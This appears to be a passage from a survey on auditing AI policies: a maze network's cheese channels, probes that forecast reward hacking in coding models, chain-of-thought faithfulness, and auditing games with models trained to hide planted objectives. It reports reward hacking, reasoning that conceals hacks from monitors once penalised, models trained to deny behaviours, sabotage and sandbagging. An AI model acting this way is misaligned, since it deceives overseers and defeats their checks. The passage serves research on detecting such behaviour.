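*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of both techniques on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy was one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes went to the top-right corner.

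The researchers first tried to predict which it would do from the maze alone. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part. They then fitted the formula above with features of the maze in place of activations. Three features had robust effects:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
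- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Predictions from these features were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the mouse would reach the cheese, so the features removed a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. This suggests that the mouse responds to how close the cheese looks, even when there is a wall in the way, and not only to the length of the path.

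To find out how the network handled the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at its activations about halfway through. The network has 128 channels there, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. They moved the cheese, compared the grids by eye, and found 11 channels in which the high values moved with it.

Like a successful probe, this showed only that the network had information about the cheese's position. The researchers tested whether the network used this information by replacing the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels affect the mouse's moves only by encoding the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. Across 200 mazes, those values changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

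The difference of 29 percentage points is good evidence that the channels guide the mouse by the cheese's position, and the 11% means they also carry other information. The 40% was never likely to be near 100%, because the cheese can move a long way without changing the best move at a particular junction.

The most striking edit changed just one of the 32,768 numbers. The researchers set a single activation in one cheese channel to 5.5, a value they had chosen by trial on one maze, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze. They measured how well this worked by the probability of each step along the direct path to the target, averaged as

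(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, the average per-step probability over all targets was 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has a 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, chance of walking it without a wrong move. At 0.695, the chance is about 2.6%. The mouse can still arrive after a detour, so its chance of reaching the target is higher, but Mini and colleagues rightly call the control partial.

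Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top right corner, as expected if the mouse was still drawn to that corner. The 11 channels explain the goal the designers wanted, which was reaching the cheese. An auditor would be at least as interested in the pull towards the corner, because the mouse can walk past the cheese even when the network accurately represents where it is.

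### Signs of reward hacking before it becomes frequent

Probes would be more useful if they could expose a fault before it appeared in behaviour. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for early signs of faults in language models learning to program. They tried to measure three abilities, together named PRIME: telling whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and identifying a gap in the tests that would let a wrong solution pass.

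The main experiments used a model with 14 billion parameters. Its reward was the fraction of tests passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. One allowed the model to submit an object that counts as equal to anything. The researchers measured true performance with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

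The paper uses "probe" for two different things. Direct probes are questions put to the model, and the forecasts of reward hacking are based on these. At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same fixed solutions and asked it about each of the three parts, without showing it any test results. Two other language models then scored its answers from 0 to 5. Activation probes, described below, use the network's internal activations.

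The three abilities appeared in order. The model's scores passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 of training for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the tests and step 103 for identifying loopholes. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two successive evaluations, began at about step 164.

For the forecast, the researchers combined the answers into one score, the share of hacked solutions on which the model got at least 4 out of 5 for all three parts. It passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking. They chose that threshold to describe the curve, although they report that nearby values give the same order. A fairer test is whether the score adds anything to the current hack rate. The table shows the hack rate 20 steps later, across 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began:

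| Hack rate now | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that hardly ever hacked but scored high later hacked more than one that already hacked fairly often but scored low. This is much stronger evidence than the 40-step lead, because almost anything that rises during training will rise before something else. But an engineer with access to the complete tests would also have had a warning, because the share of solutions that passed them peaked at 49% near step 100 and eventually fell to 12%.

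### What the activations added

The researchers then recorded the activations just before the model answered each question. For each part of PRIME, they calculated a direction by subtracting the average activations on questions where the model's answer scored 0 or 1 from the average where it scored 4 or 5. The further the activations point along this direction, the higher the probe's reading for that ability. When comparing a new high-scoring example with one that did not score high, the three directions ranked the pair correctly 85–90% of the time. They did nearly as well on types of loophole that the researchers had left out when calculating the directions.

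The activations passed their threshold at steps 22, 43 and 96, a few steps before the answers did. The researchers calculated the directions from the model at step 200, after hacking had become common, so they could give an early warning only if directions from one training run also worked in another. The labels came from the model's own answers, so the probes predict what the model is about to answer, not an independent fact about the solution.

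To test whether the directions caused hacking, Beigi and colleagues removed them while the model was writing programs, using the same kind of edit that Fein and colleagues had used on reward models. Removing all three reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or ones calculated from shuffled labels. Accuracy on coding tasks with no evaluator to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction linked to solving problems correctly cut it to 44%. This suggests that removing the three directions had not simply made the model worse at programming.

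But the model did not go back to solving the problems properly. It wrote fewer partly correct solutions that passed the faulty tests, and more solutions that failed outright. The researchers conclude that the directions causally affect how the model adapts to its evaluator, and say that removing them is "not a clean mitigation".

The effect of repairing the reward is perhaps more important for an auditor. At about step 180, with the hack rate at 40%, the researchers switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its score on the questions stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they switched back to the faulty tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

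A low hack rate after a repair therefore doesn't mean that training has erased what the model learned about the loopholes. The score measures an ability, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is hacking. During those 80 steps, a forecast based on the table would have been badly wrong, because the reward no longer encouraged the model to use that ability. Someone auditing a finished model would see only the high score, and would need to know what the model was rewarded for to interpret it.

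All these results come from coding tasks in which the researchers had planted the loopholes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is not clear whether current methods of studying a network's internal mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Probing has found a wide range of information in activations, they note, but researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. They also list false confidence from a partial understanding among the risks of these methods. The maze network shows how that could happen, since its 11 channels looked like a complete account of cheese-seeking until the researchers moved the real cheese.

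### Testing written reasoning with hints

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is much easier to read than its activations. It looks like an explanation of the answer, but the model generates it as text, and training may have shaped it to sound sensible. The usual way to check it is a hint experiment:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor guessed a particular answer.
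3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue's influence.

The second and third steps form an intervention test, which establishes that the cue affected the answer and therefore that leaving it out of the reasoning is a fault. The test must account for the fact that a model can change its answer by chance. Suppose a model switches to the suggested answer on 30 questions out of 100, but would have switched to the same answer on 6 of those if asked again without the cue. If its reasoning mentions the cue's influence 12 times, the disclosure rate is 40% (12/30) for all switches but 50% (12/24) for those the cue caused.

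The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Šekrst (2026) summarizes the findings in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. The models often disclosed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. Training that rewarded only right answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. In training environments where the reward had an exploitable flaw, the models learned to exploit it but generally didn't mention this in their reasoning, even though training didn't penalise them for mentioning it. Rewards based only on outcomes are unaffected by what a model writes in its reasoning, just as they are unaffected by a needless web search.

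Models vary a lot in how often their written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) gave two models difficult science questions with hints and had four language models judge the reasoning. Where a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Each rate describes one model's behavior with one kind of hint, not written reasoning in general.

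### What faithful reasoning would have to do

Jia and colleagues set out three requirements, using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer.

The reasoning should be sufficient, which means that somebody who reads C can tell what A will be. In terms of information theory, the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low. It should be complete, so that once C is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer:

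I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≈ 0.

And it should be necessary, in the sense that changing C changes A.

Suppose a model writes identical reasoning with and without a hint, but answers B with the hint and D without it. If half the prompts contain the hint, B and D are equally likely to someone who reads only the reasoning, so that reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Seeing the prompt as well removes all of that uncertainty, so 1 bit of information went from the prompt to the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

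Hint experiments test whether written reasoning is complete, but only for the cue that the experimenter thought of. Other experiments test whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Šekrst describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or paraphrased it and watched whether the answer changed. Models differed widely in how much they relied on the text, and larger, more capable ones seemed to rely on it less. Tutek and colleagues instead removed the information in particular reasoning steps from the model's weights. The model's predictions depended on some steps but not others.

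Jia and colleagues also wanted measures that need no specially designed hint. One calculates how sensitive the answer is to each word of the prompt and the reasoning, then takes the prompt's share of the total. A large share suggests that the prompt affects the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. This measure correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as the more faithful of the two models. Another measure, which recorded how much a model's answers changed when its reasoning was hidden, ranked them in the wrong order. With only two models to rank, a meaningless measure would be right half the time, so a correct ranking is weaker evidence for a measure than an incorrect one is against it.

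### Training models to mention what influenced them

One response is to train models to admit such influences, as Turpin and colleagues did in 2025. The admission is then a trained behaviour, so a model could learn to attribute every answer to the professor. It would score perfectly on questions where the cue changed its answer but be no more faithful than before. Tests should therefore also include questions where the cue made no difference and count the false admissions.

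Jia and colleagues change how the model learns from the reward, but not the reward itself. In the simplest version, the model writes its reasoning and answer as usual, but during the training update, the part of the network that produces the answer has no direct access to the prompt. The update can then strengthen only routes to the answer that pass through the reasoning.

In one of their programming tasks, a model sees buggy code and the tests that a fix must pass. The model can earn the reward by hard-coding a table of the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. The researchers report that their methods made this kind of reward hacking more visible in the reasoning, but made models less likely to follow wrong hints only in some settings. A more accurate explanation helps an auditor even where the hacking continues, but it does not fix the policy.

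### Does an unmentioned cue make the reasoning useless?

Šekrst draws a strong conclusion from the evidence, that the chain of thought "was never really their own reasoning in the first place", but a chain of thought can fail the completeness test and still pass the others. A model might work through a long calculation, rely on every step, and then choose between the two remaining answers based on the professor's remark. Its written reasoning would leave out that one cause and be accurate about the rest. The text would still meet the standard in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which is whether reading it helps someone predict what the model will do on altered inputs.

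The hints are also easy to use. A model can copy an answer from the prompt without working anything out, whereas finding a way around software tests may take several steps. Šekrst cites work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggesting that answers depend more on the written reasoning when a problem requires more computation. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to look for reward hacking by reasoning models in coding tasks. This monitor was far more effective when it could read the models' reasoning than when it saw only their actions and outputs, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored.

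How much silence tells an auditor depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions use a shortcut, and the reasoning never mentions one falsely. If it mentions 20% of the real ones, the chance that a solution with no mention uses a shortcut is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) = 8.2%,

hardly lower than the 10% before anyone read the reasoning. At a disclosure rate of 90% it would be 1.1%. But an auditor who reads 1,000 solutions at the lower rate should still find about 20 admissions, which is plenty to discover that the shortcut exists. Written reasoning is a good place to look for a habit and a poor basis for clearing an individual answer.

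Activations can sometimes reveal what written reasoning leaves out. Šekrst describes a study in which Anthropic traced the computations inside its Claude 3.5 Haiku model and found cases where the model had been given an answer and made up plausible reasoning to support it. In the PRIME experiments, direct questioning revealed the model's knowledge of loopholes without access to its activations. About a third of that knowledge was missing from the model's reasoning during training.

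### When the reward damages the explanation

All this assumes that training does not reward or penalize the content of the written reasoning. If it does, the policy learns to write whatever increases its reward.

Suppose a model earns 1 for passing a set of tests, and a grader subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. Honest work that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average. A shortcut that always passes earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. The penalty was meant to favour honest work, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most. In the terms used for hand-written rewards, the designer has penalised a proxy (mentioning the shortcut) instead of the harm (using it).

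Google found this pattern in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

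Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with it became 61% less common in the reasoning. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved when it had grown.

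The run was small and not part of any production model. The evidence that the penalty was responsible is fairly good, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run Google used for comparison, where the reasoning was hidden from the grader. Baker and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose. When they put too much training pressure on the reasoning, their models kept hacking but stopped revealing it. Google cites its own run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

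Such a policy is harder to follow than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects similar incidents at another developer. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed. Exposure alone doesn't establish how much the reasoning changed, but it means nobody can assume it stayed the same.

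Keeping the reasoning away from the grader may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that in toy environments, when a model was penalised only for stating in its final output that it had cheated in a certain way, the statement disappeared from its reasoning too. A likely reason, which Šekrst takes from Korbak and colleagues, is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can change the other.

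An auditor who relies on a model's reasoning therefore also needs to know which parts of the model's writing the grader could see during training, and what it penalised. Google could measure the unmentioned hacks only because it could compare the reasoning with signs of hacking in the solutions.

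## Tests of audits on agents whose bias is known

An auditor who examines a new policy usually has no other way to find out what is wrong with it. If the audit finds nothing, either the policy is sound or the auditor missed a fault. To learn how often auditors miss faults, researchers give them policies whose faults are already known. Researchers should include sound policies too, because an auditor who called every policy faulty would never miss a fault.

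### Checking a suspicion is easier than forming one

Suppose an engineer suspects that the delivery robot relies on blue mailboxes and has a test that detects a real dependence 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the suspicion was as likely to be right as wrong before the test, a positive result makes it about 95% likely to be right.

An engineer who doesn't suspect any particular feature might run the same test on 1,000 features of the street, of which only one matters. This should produce about 50 false alarms, so any one positive result has less than a 2% chance of being the real dependence. Repeating the test on the positives would leave two or three false alarms, provided the errors are random. A blind search can therefore work if each test takes little effort and the right feature is on the list. That feature may not be obvious, since researchers took about a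 decade to suspect the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that performed two auditing tasks on language models with planted behaviours. One agent received the name of a behaviour and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent had to find behaviours that nobody had named. It found 7 out of 10, but only by producing a large number of suspicious conversations for a person to review. The two figures measure different things, but the second task left more work to people.

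### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggested training agents on altered reward functions and asking people what each agent is working to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out such a test with four DQN agents that played Ms. Pac-Man for different rewards:

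- 1 point for each dot eaten
- 1 point for each energy pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill has turned it blue
- 0.5 points for every step alive
- −0.5 points for every step alive, so that the best policy is to die quickly

The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person answered 16 questions, four for each explanation method. Each question showed one moment of play with an explanation of the agent's decision. The participant then chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

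| What the participant saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Text describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map made with SARFA | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per method, chance alone would typically shift these percentages by about 2 points, so the bottom two rows are close to guessing. People did better with the reward forecasts mainly because they identified the agent trained to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent whose forecasts included negative rewards. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

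The videos helped with every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for hunting ghosts. But a video of the agent's play hardly explains its network. It shows what the agent does next, and people might have done as well by watching an ordinary game.

Participants were poor judges of how much they had understood. They rated the descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, although they answered correctly only about half as often with the descriptions. They gave the reward forecasts the lowest score in every rating, even though these produced the second most accurate answers. With the next-action descriptions, participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, and only about 28% of those were right. A developer who chose an explanation method by asking users whether they understood it could easily choose one that doesn't help them understand the agent.

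### Why the saliency maps led to the wrong goal

The most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants most often mistook the dot-eating agent for the ghost-hunting one, the agent trained to lose a life for the dot-eating one, and the ghost-hunting agent and the one that tried to survive for each other. If the saliency maps had merely been uninformative, the wrong answers should have been spread fairly evenly.

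Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between people and networks. A viewer sees which objects the map highlights and infers what a player who cared about them would be trying to do. This works only if the network relies on the same objects as a person with the same goal. As in Pong, the maps also don't show how the agent responds to an object, so a highlighted ghost is consistent with either chasing ghosts or fleeing from them. SARFA explains one move at a time, and many moves serve several goals equally well.

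These results are weaker evidence about expert auditors. The participants needed no technical background, took a median of 14 minutes over the whole survey, and had to get only one of two introductory questions right. Several wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them. People who spent longer did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.325 between time and accuracy. An expert could look at hundreds of moments instead of one, compare several methods, and move a ghost to see how the agent responds. Explanations helped people more in the hint-pixel and Space Invaders studies, where participants compared two agents and could look at many frames from each.

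In another way, the test was easier than a real audit, because the right answer was always one of four on the screen. An expert who audits an unfamiliar policy has to think of the possible goals first. Experts may be overconfident too, and the study gives no reason to assume otherwise.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already tested explanations of image classifiers in a similar way in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all the training pictures of one class. In one data set, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried the tag.

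They confirmed the fault with an intervention test. A network counted as faulty if adding the mark to pictures it had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them to the marked class. It counted as clean if none of the marks moved more than 10%. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- feature attribution, including a method called SmoothGrad
- TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies
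- influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction

When the researchers knew which mark to look for, attribution and TCAV usually revealed the tag and the stripes but were less reliable for the blur. On tagged hand X-rays, the attribution maps of faulty networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

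But the maps of clean networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to that ideal map. On pictures of dogs, one method even scored higher for the clean network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it, unless the auditor has a clean network for comparison. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but a user must already suspect the tag to specify it.

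The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Clean network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
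|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and the warning turned the faulty network down. SmoothGrad made people more doubtful about the faulty network than about the clean one, but a median of 3 would hardly stop anyone from using the faulty one. The influence functions made people equally doubtful about both networks.

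### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each of three planted marks (a square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They then used explanations from 70 networks of each type to train a classifier to predict whether a single explanation came from a faulty or a clean network. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each type, so guessing would score 50%.

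On attribution maps, the classifier scored 72% to 83% for one set of shapes and 99% to 100% for the other. For the second set, it did almost as well on unmarked pictures from classes that had never carried the mark. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would reveal the fault to a person.

The two results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person who does not know the mark can discover it from explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain any information about the fault. The classifier used by Cardozo and colleagues had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, but an auditor who has never seen the fault has no such examples. Even a correct verdict of "faulty" would not show whether the network relied on a square or a stripe.

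The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the mark. The faulty networks had trained on altered pictures and the clean ones on ordinary pictures, so the classifier could have used any side effect of that difference to tell them apart. A good follow-up would train the classifier on networks whose training pictures were marked with squares and test it on networks whose pictures were marked with stripes.

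Both papers deal with single pictures, whereas a policy also affects which situations it meets next.

### The hidden-objective audit

An auditor of a language model can also ask it questions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They first taught it about supposed biases of reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them, for instance by recommending bottled water too often. They later trained it to conceal this objective.

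Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This is much closer to a real audit than choosing from four goals. But the team that failed had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. One team is also a small sample, especially because auditors differ in skill. More evidence is hard to collect because the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

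Anthropic therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh repeatedly. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck with an early idea. If attempts were independent, ten would include at least one success 75% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise which report was right. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too favourable because Anthropic used this game while developing the agent.

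The most useful tools were interpretability methods and a search engine for the training data. The search engine may be less useful for a bias that arises from reward alone. For example, the delivery robot's training data contain only streets where the mailbox rule happens to work, so a search would not find a description of the rule.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing on a single model cannot show which auditing tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models from Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They planted 14 behaviours across these models, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or writing programs that pass the given tests without solving the problem.

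Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents that describe it. All four were then trained to deny it. In each pair, one model learned to imitate conversations without confessions, while the other was also penalised for confessing.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the test model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations.

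| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

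The best tools were all black-box, but their advantage came from the helper, which wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than plain chat, partly because the auditor often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the auditor never used it. Most of the white-box tools always reported on the same 50 prompts, so the auditor could not use them to test a specific suspicion. The ranking therefore applies to these versions of the tools and does not prove that black-box access is enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

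How the researchers had planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. On models trained with documents, raw text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because those models had learned the behaviour from that kind of text. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points.

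On average, white-box tools helped only with document-trained models that were not penalized for confessing. For those models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. This may explain why interpretability was so valuable in the hidden-objective game, since that model had also learned from documents.

### From evidence to a correct guess

Extra evidence helped only when the auditor knew how to use it. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. Using chat alone on one document-trained model, the auditor uncovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With two of the tools that had a helper, it succeeded in 15.

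In the audit of a model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. These features were a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hard-coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with picking the right one from a huge number of possibilities.

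Some tools created false leads. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the auditor wasted time investigating. The success rate understates this problem because an auditor receives a full score even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, and a developer would have to investigate all ten.

Measuring false alarms properly requires auditing harmless models as well. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included some in a test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that sabotaged the company's work and did not flag two harmless ones. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and a procedure that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless models would still clear both of these about half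 the time.

### Are planted biases too easy to find?

Training a model on a single topic can leave traces in its activations that ordinary training doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated web text. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the differences corresponded to words like "culinary". An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, even with ten times as many questions.

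The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed in enough unrelated text, although this sometimes also weakened the planted belief. Broad training for chat left few or no traces. Mixing may be one reason AuditBench's conversation-trained models were harder to audit, since half of their training conversations were ordinary.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven training methods. The method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could read a behaviour, even after controlling for how strongly the model showed it. Mixing the behaviour into a model's normal training, which is more realistic, often made it harder to read than adding it afterwards. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in models' medical reasoning. They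 argue that a model with a planted bias should keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking text and activations.

Audits can instead study behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to look for its cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

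They then showed a second language model such conversations and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions for either model studied. Similar tools had helped with planted behaviours, where they often revealed a concept absent from the prompt, whereas the causes of the natural behaviours were already visible in the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the link between them.

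This is a strong reason not to assume that success with planted behaviours will carry over, but it has limits. The second model could not use the tools to change activations. It was also given a suspicion to judge, so a tool that helps auditors form suspicions might still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones.

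Researchers can also create a known bias by planting a correlation in the training tasks and training the agent on reward, as they did with the cheese in the corner. The language-model agent that learned to search the web when it saw a web-index line would make a good subject for a blind audit, because its designers know about the habit and no document in its training describes it.
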